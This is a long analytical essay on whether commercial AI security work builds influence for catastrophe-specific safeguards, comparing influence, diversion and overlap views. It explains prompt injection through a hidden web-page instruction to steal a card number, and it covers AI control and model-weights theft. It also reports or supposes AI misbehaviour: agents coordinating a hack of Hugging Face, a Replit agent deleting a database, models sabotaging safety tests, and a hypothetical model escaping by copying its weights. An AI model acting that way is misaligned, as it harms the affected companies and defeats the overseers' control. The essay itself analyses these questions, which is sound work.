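# Does working on commercially demanded AI security win influence for catastrophic-risk measures?

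## Commercial AI security and the measures no customer asks for

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and tools they can reach, from people who want to steal, manipulate or misuse them. Much of this work is commercial, meaning that customers, developers or regulated firms already pay for it. For example, companies buy software that stops an AI assistant from leaking customer records, and AI developers pay outsiders to look for ways around their models' safeguards.

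Some of the people who do commercial AI security work, or could do it, are safety-motivated, meaning that their own statements or funding show they choose their work mainly for its effect on the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems. They also want developers and governments to adopt catastrophe-specific measures, which are safeguards whose main benefit is preventing mass harm or loss of control and which ordinary customers do not ask for. People disagree about whether commercial security work helps get these measures adopted. The influence thesis is that doing such work now leads to their adoption later. The diversion thesis is that it mainly takes safety-motivated people away from neglected work. The overlap view is that much commercial security work lowers catastrophic risk directly, whatever influence it brings.

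### Safety and security

Engineers separated safety from security long before they applied either word to AI. In the nuclear field, negotiators treated accidents as a safety matter and malicious actors as a security matter, and the two acquired different treaties and rules for sharing information. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to AI. It defines safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. For most purposes, both papers draw the same line between harm that involves an attacker and harm that doesn't.

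The two definitions give conflicting answers about misuse. If a terrorist persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the harm passes from the system to the outside world, which suggests a safety problem, but someone intended it, which suggests a security problem. Qi and colleagues found that researchers also use the terms differently, with some placing security problems inside AI safety and others treating safety as part of security.

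Lin and colleagues use an example from computer networking that shows why the difference matters to an engineer. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If noise corrupts the message, the checksum no longer matches, and Bob knows there is an error. The checksum is useless against an intelligent eavesdropper, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Qi and colleagues make a related point about probability. A fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses may occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case, while safety engineers can often work from estimated frequencies.

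Funders have followed the same division. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems explicitly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. DARPA, the US defence research agency, supported that research through its own programme.

Even so, security failures often lead to safety failures. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car, for example, can crash it. The connection has become closer with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Large language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote the first version of its catastrophic-risk policy. They can now browse the web, run code and operate computers. A user could ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may have acted before anyone can intervene.

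A rule that an agent must not delete files protects against both the agent's own mistakes and an attacker who has taken it over. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), whether such a rule counts as safety or security depends on the source of the risk being considered, not on the rule's wording. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) treats safety as the umbrella term and security failures as one cause of unsafe actions.

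Research has been slower to combine safety and security. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of work on validating agents, covers 61 papers on safety in the broad sense. Of these, 23 deal with functional safety (hazard analysis, safe stops, handing control back to a person), 29 with attacks, and only 9 with both. The survey also warns that addressing one is not enough to cover the other, since a defence against malicious instructions may not work with a graceful shutdown procedure.

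Sometimes the agent is the attacker. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions that OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an ordinary security breach for Hugging Face, but it was also a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own systems had done harm it did not intend.

### Basic terms

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in data an AI system reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for a shopping assistant to send the user's card number to the attacker. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and the data it is working on as one stream of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Security researchers also call the attack agent hijacking when it makes an agent act for the attacker.

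An insider threat is harm by a person or AI system with legitimate access. The usual example is an engineer who copies confidential files before leaving for a competitor, and the inclusion of AI systems is newer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version of the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, includes a plan to log internal AI development and search the logs for worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

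Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals a copy could run the model on private machines without the developer's filters. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of the money, data and computing power that went into training.

AI control is research on limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. One technique is to have a person or a more trusted model review each change that a powerful model makes to a company's code. Researchers only have to determine whether the powerful model could do serious damage if it were untrustworthy, not whether it actually is.

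One catastrophe-specific measure is the set of filters that Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. They monitor what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They moderately increase computing costs and occasionally block a legitimate question. A law firm that rents the model bears a little of that cost and would probably never notice if the filters were removed.

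### Who pays for what

Businesses pay to protect the AI tools their staff and customers use from attackers and leaks of confidential data. Gartner (2026), a technology market research firm, estimated in August that spending on securing AI would reach about $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than the year before, and almost $4.8 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure includes $508 million for securing AI applications and $433 million for products that control how employees use AI. According to Tarre (2026), in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*, the total covers tools that protect AI models, applications and internal use, but excludes cybersecurity products that merely contain AI.

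These forecasts come from a firm that also advises the vendors, and nearly half of the 2026 total falls under "other", so they are a better guide to the market's size than to its contents. The market is small compared with conventional security. Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) projected $244 billion in spending on information security of all kinds in 2026, more than eighty times the total for AI security.

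Customers' fears are clearer. Gartner predicts that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit prompt injection and weaknesses in access control. In March Gartner (2026) also described security chiefs extending data loss prevention to the data that AI agents request. Data loss prevention is an established kind of software that blocks confidential material from leaving a company.

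Developers pay for testing as well as for their own defences. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that rewards outsiders who find ways past its weapons filters, and its 2026 policy sets the goal of having internal testers who can find more of these gaps than all the bounty's participants combined. Developers have an obvious commercial motive to spend on their own defences, since the model weights are their product, but the bounty shows that they sometimes pay for catastrophe-specific measures too. A measure is catastrophe-specific if it is meant to reduce catastrophic risk and ordinary customers don't ask for it. A company may still adopt one out of conviction, caution or fear of regulation.

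Philanthropy funds much of the rest. In 2024, Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people. It committed $351 million in 2025 and says it is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that pioneered AI control. FAR.AI, another safety research group, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and Coefficient Giving was among the main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Philanthropic gifts also partly fund RAND's research on protecting AI developers from theft.

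One grant-maker's commitments for 2026 thus come to more than a third of Gartner's figure for the whole commercial market. The comparison is rough, because many grants run over several years and pay for research unrelated to security. Still, catastrophe-specific work has its own large source of money, though from a small number of donors, and does not depend on what companies have left over.

### One safeguard with two uses, and one with few buyers

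Access control limits who or what can read, change or run something. An insurer that uses an agent to answer emails about claims might let it open only the claim each email is about. If a malicious email hijacks the agent, the attacker gets one file, not the whole database. The insurer would pay for this even if it had no opinion about AI catastrophe, because it would lose money and customers if the data leaked.

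The same kind of rule protects the weights inside an AI company. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to them, and says it took this practice from other security-conscious organisations. The rule also works when the untrusted party is a model, because it can be enforced without knowing whether a request comes from a thief, a hijacked agent or a misaligned one. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends dividing up internal systems, restricting what models can reach and reviewing their code, so that misaligned systems in high-stakes settings have few opportunities for sabotage.

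For its most demanding capability threshold, the policy recommends that the industry adopt controls strong enough to bind every employee, including the chief executive. Such controls are stricter than any insurer needs from a supplier of claims software.

Demand for security is weaker still when the attacker is a state. A criminal gang wants something it can sell, and a developer that keeps gangs out has protected most of what its customers care about. A foreign intelligence service can spend far more, wait for years and recruit insiders. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the security researcher Sella Nevo gives two reasons why the market will not pay for enough protection, even though developers want to guard their intellectual property. First, most of the damage would fall on others. If a foreign power planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime,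 the developer's peacetime profits would be unaffected. Second, a developer that spent heavily on security while its rivals did not would fall behind them. Nevo is arguing for a government programme, which gives him a reason to stress the market's failure, but both problems are familiar from other industries where those who pay for a precaution are not those who benefit.

Expense and disruption also discourage companies from adopting the strongest security measures. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the techniques behind AI models, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judge that the lower levels of protection match what good companies already do. The highest levels could require isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel, and some of this may be impossible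 without a government's help. They expect protecting model weights to disrupt daily work less, because a company can keep weights in one place. But Nevo estimates that full-scale data centres able to withstand the most capable states would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) observes that users' demand for safety and security may rise or fall depending on how AI companies choose to make money. A defence ministry running a model on secret material would presumably care a great deal about foreign spies.

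Even a developer that takes the threat seriously has not yet promised to defend against it on its own. The security controls Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its 2026 policy says that more dangerous models would probably need protection at about the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which are ranked by the attackers they can withstand. But the policy presents this as a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot commit to following unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's third version, reports the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because a company that kept them alone might fall behind.

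## The case that security work earns influence to use later

Most people who hold the influence thesis discuss security as part of a broader effort to persuade safety-motivated people to found companies. Security is the part of AI safety that businesses already know how to buy. The fullest recent statement of the thesis is *AI Safety Needs Startups*, a March 2026 essay by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk. They admit that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but argue that the founders, early staff and investors of a successful company "acquire capital, credibility, and influence that they can reinvest in safety", which founders of non-profits mostly can't do. Many of the products they suggest are commercial security work, such as attack testing sold as a service and guardrails for companies' internal AI systems. One reader advised founders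 to enter the market through security, because businesses already fear security problems and pay to solve them.

The software consultancy AE Studio had made a similar case earlier in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. It advised would-be founders to start with a small problem, or even with ordinary consulting, and become more ambitious later. AE Studio was following this advice itself. Most of its consulting had nothing to do with alignment at the time, but it planned to move into alignment as it grew.

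Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, makes an investor's version of the case in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He compares AI with air travel, which billions of people trust because of decades of safety work. He also argues that cybersecurity, by his figure a $300 billion industry, makes the internet economy possible rather than slowing it down. Ralston has a financial stake in this view, because he founded the Safe AI Fund (SAIF), which invests in AI safety startups and has backed all three companies he describes as examples. (Mawby is building an AI safety company too.) But Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. Anyone who agrees with him still has to explain how profitable work would lead to measures against catastrophic risks, and influence is the obvious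 candidate.

### Four routes to influence

Commercial security work could bring influence through credibility, relationships, position or resources. The essays tend to treat these as one, but each works differently and can fail even if the others don't.

Researchers earn credibility by solving problems that other people recognise. Suppose a researcher shows a bank that a hidden instruction in an email makes its AI agent forward account details, and then fixes the flaw. The bank's head of security can confirm that the attack worked before the fix and failed after it. Later the same researcher warns that a model might sabotage the tests meant to catch its misbehaviour. The head of security can't check this claim as easily, but has reason to take it seriously because the researcher's earlier warning was right.

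Social psychologists call this kind of credit "idiosyncrasy credit". The International Leadership Association's *Lifetime Achievement Awardee*, a profile of the psychologist Edwin Hollander, describes his model of it, which concerns how followers give or withdraw support when a leader proposes a change. Wildeford (2014), in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, gave people in the effective altruism movement a simpler version. An audience will tolerate only so much oddness from one person, so it is better to be conventional about most things and save the oddness for what matters. In these terms, fixing prompt injection earns credit and asking for a catastrophe-specific measure uses it up.

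An ongoing relationship with a customer gives a supplier access as well as a reputation. Security teams usually start a new supplier on a small, limited job. If the supplier finds real flaws and keeps them confidential, the next job may involve more sensitive systems, and eventually the team may ask for advice before it has decided what to build. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, is a partial example. According to its *AI Agent Monitoring*, Apollo ran a pilot project with Anthropic and then another with OpenAI in September 2026, in which it attacked the automatic review feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the weaknesses Apollo found. Apollo now plans to concentrate on embedded evaluations, in which outside testers work inside a developer.

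Suppliers also learn things that outsiders don't. BlueDot Impact argues that nobody announces new threats publicly, and that researchers without constant experience of deployed AI can't tell which details matter. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn (2026), Apollo's chief executive, expects paying customers to provide examples of real failures that a company would otherwise struggle to get. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means AI able to carry out research projects that would take an expert at least six months. One reader pointed out that the customers' examples might contain private code, which would make them hard to share with other researchers.

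The client also gains from the relationship, sometimes in ways that don't help safety. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a would-be founder reports hearing that a testing company would merely do the AI developers' homework and "safety-wash" them, making them look safer than they are.

Position means being able to make a safeguard the default, for example by controlling a widely used product or sitting on a committee. Mawby and Landes give the example of Cloudflare, which began as a content delivery network, storing copies of websites close to their visitors so that pages load faster. So many sites came to rely on Cloudflare that its security decisions now affect billions of people. Similarly, WhatsApp built in an encryption method that cryptographers had already worked out, and billions of users had it without needing to ask. A safety-motivated company whose software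 sat between businesses and their AI agents could likewise switch on a safeguard for every customer at once.

Regulation might follow, since a regulator can hardly require a product that nobody sells. As BlueDot Impact writes in its essay, "If companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety." Expertise can also directly earn someone a place in a drafting group or on a board. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) mentions that one of its governance staff led the chapter on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risk. OpenAI gave a board seat to Zico Kolter, a researcher known for his work on attacking models.

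The corporate examples are successes picked in hindsight, and in most of them the company gave its customers something they wanted or at least didn't mind. The closest match to a catastrophe-specific measure is another of BlueDot Impact's cases. The clothing company Levi Strauss audited its suppliers and insisted on minimum standards for their workers, even though better factory conditions don't improve a pair of jeans. But Levi Strauss was a large buyer that could dictate terms to its suppliers. An AI security company would have a much harder task, because it would be a supplier asking its buyers to accept a burden.

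Resources are the money and staff that a company can later put into work nobody will pay for. Mawby and Landes cite an estimate of about $190 billion in venture capital for AI in 2025. They also liken a $180 million funding round by one company, Flapping Airplanes, to what some of the largest AI safety grant-makers spend in a year. The round is about half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 and less than a fifth of what it expects to commit in 2026, so the comparison now favours investors less than it did. Hobbhahn expects that organisations will be able to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that investors will provide such money faster than donors.

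Revenue has not yet replaced philanthropy at Apollo, though. When Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a company, it said donors would continue to support its governance work and some of its research in part.

### Whether standing carries over

All four routes depend on three assumptions. Standing earned in one subject must carry over to another, the people who earned it must keep their original aims, and they must be in place when a developer or government is ready to decide. Even if each assumption is likely to hold, all three together can be unlikely. For example, if each had a 70% chance of holding (an invented figure), given that the ones before it held, all three would hold only about a third of the time.

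Hobbhahn defends a related assumption that technical lessons from today's commercial problems will apply to more capable systems. He thinks his whole argument depends on this and says that people who reject it should reject his conclusion. But reputation doesn't carry over in the same way as technical knowledge. A monitor that catches leaks of confidential code might also catch a misaligned model, whatever the customer thinks of its developers. That customer might trust the developers about leaks but dismiss their views on loss of control as eccentric.

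Commercial AI security and catastrophic risk have at least moved closer together. Hobbhahn says that since late 2024 researchers have observed early versions of failures that theorists had predicted, and that ordinary customers sometimes see them too, as when an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, expects people to pay for solutions when they begin to feel such problems. That would help with harms that arrive gradually, but less with catastrophes, which people need to prevent before anyone has felt one.

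### Asking for something costly

Even where trust earned through security work carries over to catastrophic-risk measures, it may not last. A security supplier earns trust by recommending things the customer already wants, and may lose it on first recommending a safeguard that slows the product down or delays its release. A supplier who expects this reaction may keep putting off the recommendation.

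Leahy and Gabe, who want all progress towards AGI to stop, say they have met many people in AI safety who privately favour a halt but publicly support milder policies so that politicians and AI companies will keep taking them seriously. Leahy and Gabe call this lying for personal gain. One reader replied that a person can honestly campaign for a minimum wage of $15 while preferring $20, provided they don't hide the preference. That answers the charge of dishonesty, but people who protect their influence so carefully may still never use it.

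Nate Soares doubts that influence earned through security work is necessary. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who talk about lesser dangers draw attention away from the real ones and also sound evasive. His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five responded with strong praise. Many of the book's endorsers had no previous relationship with either of them. If officials will listen to blunt warnings from people they don't know, there is less reason to spend years earning their trust through security contracts.

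Praising a book takes less commitment than adopting a safeguard, yet Soares reports that none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. He also acknowledges that this sort of evidence is hard to interpret. One of his friends helped to draft SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on safety reports from AI companies. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, while Soares concluded that the bill's mildness had hidden the danger from politicians. He accepts that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

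His argument also does not count against security work as such. Someone can sell defences against prompt injection and talk openly about extinction, and Hobbhahn comes close to doing both. His company, Apollo Research, has asked for something that developers may find burdensome. In late September 2026, it called for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack. It made this request in the same month as its pilot with OpenAI, so the commercial tie did not stop it from speaking up. But Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so this is a weaker test than a request to abandon a profitable model would be.

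### Keeping the original aims

Customers can change a company's aims before it has any influence to use. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that they will pay more for capability tests or training environments. Or the developers might be too small a market, so the company turns to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with catastrophe. Hobbhahn worries that founders, including himself, will justify each step as good for safety in the long run, for example by arguing that a bigger company can afford a bigger safety budget.

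OpenAI is the usual cautionary example. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* recounts that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit committed to safety and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year, complaining that safety had become a lower priority. OpenAI's history is an imperfect guide to what happens to a security supplier, because OpenAI builds frontier models, while a security supplier has less money at stake and no competing model of its own.

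Mawby and Landes reply that grant-funded researchers follow incentives too, such as prestigious publications and funders' tastes, and can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out. They argue that when the original mission was a bad idea, drifting away from it is often good. This is a reasonable defence of startups in general but a poor defence of the influence thesis, because a company that follows its customers will move away from measures they don't ask for.

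Founders can try to protect their aims legally. One reader of *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* recommended the public benefit corporation, whose directors consider a stated purpose alongside investors' returns. The reader had seen several companies fail over conflicts between founders' goals and duties to investors. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, with SAIF among its investors. It also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The board had only three seats at the time, so the other two directors could presumably outvote Daniel Kokotajlo, the first of these mission directors.

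### Short timelines

The last assumption is that people will be in place at the right moment. If AGI is only a few years away, they may not have time to gain influence and then use it. Leahy and Gabe complain that people playing the inside game gain influence "while the time we have left to AGI keeps getting shorter". Apollo announced itself in 2023, and by 2026 one of its staff was leading a chapter of the international report. Apollo did this as a non-profit, so three years is only a rough guide to how long a company would need.

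BlueDot Impact's essay replies to the objection that markets can leave obvious gaps for years. People had paid online since the 1990s, but Stripe, whose software made it easy for programmers to accept payments, dates only from 2010. If time is short, a founder who brings a safety product to market six months early may therefore do a great deal of good. But that good would come from the product, so this reply supports the overlap view and gives no reason to expect that the founder will also have time to win influence to use later.

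A commenter on Hobbhahn's post defends the influence thesis, arguing that founders should build whatever sells, even if it isn't the best product for safety, and then "come back a year later" with a large team and much more capital. A year is short enough to fit most forecasts. Commercial funding may also shorten the wait. Luthien, another non-profit that decided to become a company in 2026, explained that grants moved more slowly than the market it was trying to shape. However, startups take longer to earn trust than to raise money, and most have done neither after a year.

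Some important decisions will come sooner, after incidents, when developers and governments suddenly need advice and turn to people they already know. This favors people who already have standing over those starting to earn it. A security specialist with ten years of contacts can use them next month, whereas a student who founds a company in 2026 may not get a comparable hearing until 2029.

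## The case that it takes scarce people from work nobody else will do

Someone who spends three years building influence through security contracts can't spend those years on anything else. Supporters of the diversion thesis think this loss usually outweighs the benefit. They argue that companies will pay for commercial security work whoever does it, so a safety-motivated person doing it adds little, while the neglected work that person could have done stays undone.

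### What companies would pay for anyway

The argument starts with how an AI developer divides its money between safety and capabilities, meaning work that makes its models more powerful. Safety work is worth money to a developer because it protects the company's reputation and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or new regulation. The first few million dollars bring large gains because they go to the most obvious problems, and later spending brings less. A profit-seeking developer therefore adds to its safety budget until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. At that point, which economists call an equilibrium, the developer has no reason to move money in either direction.

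The table below gives an invented example. Each project costs $10 million, and the developer can also spend money on capabilities research, which earns $15 million for every $10 million spent.

| Project | What the developer earns from it |
|---|---|
| Stopping leaks of customers' data | $50 million |
| Defending agents against prompt injection | $35 million |
| Testing agents before release | $25 million |
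| Logging what agents do | $18 million |
| Protecting model weights from foreign spies | $12 million |
| Detecting models that sabotage safety tests | $2 million |

The developer pays for the first four projects, because each earns more than $15 million, and puts the rest of its money into capabilities. Suppose a donor pays a non-profit $10 million to build the logging software and give it away. The developer no longer needs to build its own, so it has $10 million to spare. Protecting the weights would earn it $12 million and capabilities research $15 million, so it chooses capabilities. The same four safety projects exist, and the donor has in effect paid for capabilities research. If the donor had paid for detecting sabotage instead, there would be five safety projects.

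In this example, the donor's gift is wasted only because capabilities research always earns the same return. If that return fell to $11 million as more money went in, the developer would spend the spare $10 million on protecting the weights, and the gift would have added a safety project.

If a safety-motivated engineer turns down a job defending agents against prompt injection, the developer hires somebody else. If she accepts for less than the developer would have had to pay anyone else as good, it may spend the savings on capabilities. Supporters of the argument consider this a minor harm, because developers' safety budgets are small. An outsider who publishes a free tool saves money for every developer that uses it.

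Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that AI companies, and non-profits with more money than universities, increasingly do the work of making AI systems safe and secure. That fits the model, but it doesn't show how much of this work the companies would do if they employed no safety-motivated people.

The work companies will pay for also changes. The Hugging Face hack gave developers stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. In the example, such an incident might raise the return on protecting the weights from $12 million to $20 million, and the developer would then pay for it. A donor who had funded the same work two months earlier would have made it happen only two months sooner. Supporters of the argument therefore advise donors to be wary of funding anything a developer might soon produce itself. They admit that ignoring this has probably not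 caused many bad grants so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophic risk.

### The work that loses someone

Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, suggests reserving the word "safety" for the part of safety that does not also help a company compete. By this definition, competition will never supply enough safety, and anyone who leaves safety work for a commercial job is hard to replace.

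For catastrophes, that neglected part is large. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes an example from the policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so a lawsuit could cost the shareholders at most the whole company, or 16% of the damage. Others would bear the rest, as in Nevo's argument for a government security programme.

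The blogger quevivasbien's *Safety and performance with competing managers* presents a formal model that also separates a company's interest from the public's. A manager chooses an amount of safety, *s*, and of performance, *p*, to maximise E[ρ(*x*)] − *c*(*s*, *p*), where *x* is the outcome, ρ(*x*) is its value to the manager, E is an average over the possible outcomes, and *c* is the cost. The manager's best choice can be bad for everyone else. The blogger then adds rival managers, suspecting that competition between them causes many of the bad outcomes.

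Alignment work can have both commercial and safety value. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) therefore advised governments, and others trying to act in the public interest, to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

Suppose a security engineer could work out how inspectors might check that a country is keeping to a treaty on AI. No customer wants this work, and few people are qualified to do it. If she joins a startup that sells defences against prompt injection, the treaty project may lose its only good candidate to a company that had several. Coefficient Giving's growing budget can pay experienced engineers, but it doesn't solve this problem because it can't quickly increase their number.

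Policy work may also be neglected. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) urges moving people and money from technical research to policy. Its author argues that without regulation, only cautious developers will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down and let reckless rivals take the lead. The author says the weakest premise may be that caution slows a developer down, and concedes that the top developers now have similar capabilities despite their differences over safety. The argument also applies only to safeguards that cost a developer more than they earn, since even a reckless developer has no reason to refuse a defence against prompt injection that pays for itself. It is therefore a reason to value policy work, but not a separate reason to think commercial security work harmful.

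### When fewer failures mean less caution

The second, more controversial part of the diversion thesis concerns governments and the public as well as companies. Visible failures make people more aware of risk, so companies spend more on safety and governments pass rules. Failures then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort shrinks again. Effort therefore tends towards the level that seems adequate given the failures people have seen. That level may be far too low, for example if models are hiding their misbehaviour.

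Governments do respond to visible failures. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that Democratic congressman Ted Lieu cited the Hugging Face hack when he and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

If the thermostat works as described, defences that make early failures rarer also remove the incidents that would have prompted others to act. This argument goes further than the one about budgets because it would apply even to work that no company would have paid for. It doesn't apply to research that has little effect on today's failures, such as ambitious approaches to aligning much more capable systems.

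Some supporters go further and think preventing early failures could be slightly harmful. They reason that today's AI systems could not take over the world even if nobody restrained them, but later systems might. AI control would then be essential until systems became too capable for it to work. Ideally, researchers would develop control methods now, perhaps in secret, and companies would switch them on only when systems could take over. In the meantime, a frightening but survivable incident might persuade governments to sign a treaty. For example, a model might copy its weights to outside computers and break into data centres before people contained it.

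Supporters qualify this argument in several ways. Governments respond to incidents slowly and unevenly, so they may do too little or too much. Small early failures may prompt safety work that prevents the larger, more persuasive ones, in which case holding back would achieve little. Nobody knows when AI systems will become able to take over, and companies may need a long time to install controls.

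Critics reply that deliberately not looking for dangerous behaviour would be a strange way to gather evidence of danger. A developer that catches a model trying to escape has evidence of the attempt without suffering the escape. The argument requires incidents that control would prevent, that would greatly increase support for action, and that carry little risk of catastrophe. A model that escapes and is later contained might qualify, but someone would have to be confident of containing it. But an attempt caught inside a company will alarm outsiders only if the company tells them.

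In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials understand it well enough to hold back a model until it is solved. He argues that solving such a problem brings the model's release forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't understand.

Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons. Anthropic's weapons filters, a catastrophe-specific measure, address this danger. If Dai is right about what leaders understand, developers would work on such filters without much outside encouragement. Defenders of the diversion thesis therefore can't assume that commercial work is replaceable and catastrophe-specific work isn't, because that depends on whether a developer would have paid for the work anyway.

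Several readers doubted that even obvious problems make leaders hold back. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". The same reader feared that Dai's advice might draw scarce researchers from urgent problems towards "fruitless navel-gazing", since people may have neglected some problems for good reasons.

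A comment on *Notes on risk compensation* raises a related doubt. Risk compensation is the tendency to use a product more dangerously when it becomes safer. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers did this as cars became safer. The commenter argued that AI developers can offset safety improvements this way only if they are holding back for safety, and saw no sign at the time that they were. If developers are already moving as fast as they can, solving a safety problem doesn't speed them up. This objection gets weaker each time a developer delays a model because of a danger that researchers could remove.

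### What could break the model

The argument about budgets assumes that one competent worker can replace another. But a safety-motivated engineer may notice that a fix only teaches a model to hide its bad behaviour, while someone working towards a better test score might not. Supporters of the diversion thesis accept this and think some people who care about catastrophe should do safety work inside AI companies. It is hard to say how much difference such people make. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that judging career advice in this field would require data on the quality of candidates and how many succeed, neither of which is available. An exceptional engineer might also be exceptional at neglected work, so her talent alone doesn't settle which job she should take.

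Companies may also set budgets in advance. If the developer in the example had fixed its safety budget at $40 million for the year, its safety team could have put the money it no longer needed for logging toward protecting the weights. The donor's gift would then have paid for additional safety. A fixed number of jobs has the opposite effect, because each person hired keeps another applicant out. A comment on *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* suggests that safety-minded staff with limited influence at a developer apply control and then delay for as long as they can. But the commenter warns that treating this influence as a fixed budget can be quite wrong.

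The model also assumes that companies know their own interests. If a developer spends less on security than would be profitable, outsiders can add to the total by doing the useful commercial work it leaves undone. Supporters of the diversion thesis think OpenAI was spending too little before the Hugging Face hack, because its safety effort had not kept pace with its models. *When is AI safety research harmful* leaves open whether AI company leaders tend to be too cautious or too bold for their own good, because people generally dislike risk but are bad at thinking about unlikely disasters. It adds that research can do harm if it lowers the risk just enough for a developer to release a system that is still far too dangerous for everyone else.

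Some work changes what companies want. A researcher who shows that a model sabotages its safety tests might raise the return on detecting sabotage from $2 million to $20 million in the example, and the developer would then fund detection on its own. Dai thinks that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it. One reader suggested that people could join Anthropic and explain such problems to its employees, and Dai agreed that this was a good point. A comment on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* allows a similar exception, although the commenter thinks that alignment work inside AI companies is almost by definition on legible problems.

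Remmelt objected to jobs at AI companies in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that such jobs can be the best career step for some people, even outside safety teams. A job can be a good career step without adding much to safety while it lasts, so this defence depends partly on what people do afterwards.

Dai also advises people to move on once a problem becomes legible, and warns that habit and institutional momentum will make this difficult. A security company would find it especially hard, because its customers start paying at about the point when Dai would want its founders to leave.

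## The case that the same work already lowers catastrophic risk

According to the overlap view, an engineer who defends AI agents against prompt injection may already be lowering catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone asks for her advice. If so, any influence she gains is a bonus. Less is also lost if she leaves neglected work for a security job, because both are useful. But there is still a loss if another engineer would soon have built the same defence.

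Much of the case for this view comes from arguments researchers made in 2023, when chatbots were easy to fool and could do little on their own. The arguments concerned adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave well even when someone chooses inputs to make it fail.

### Models that check other models

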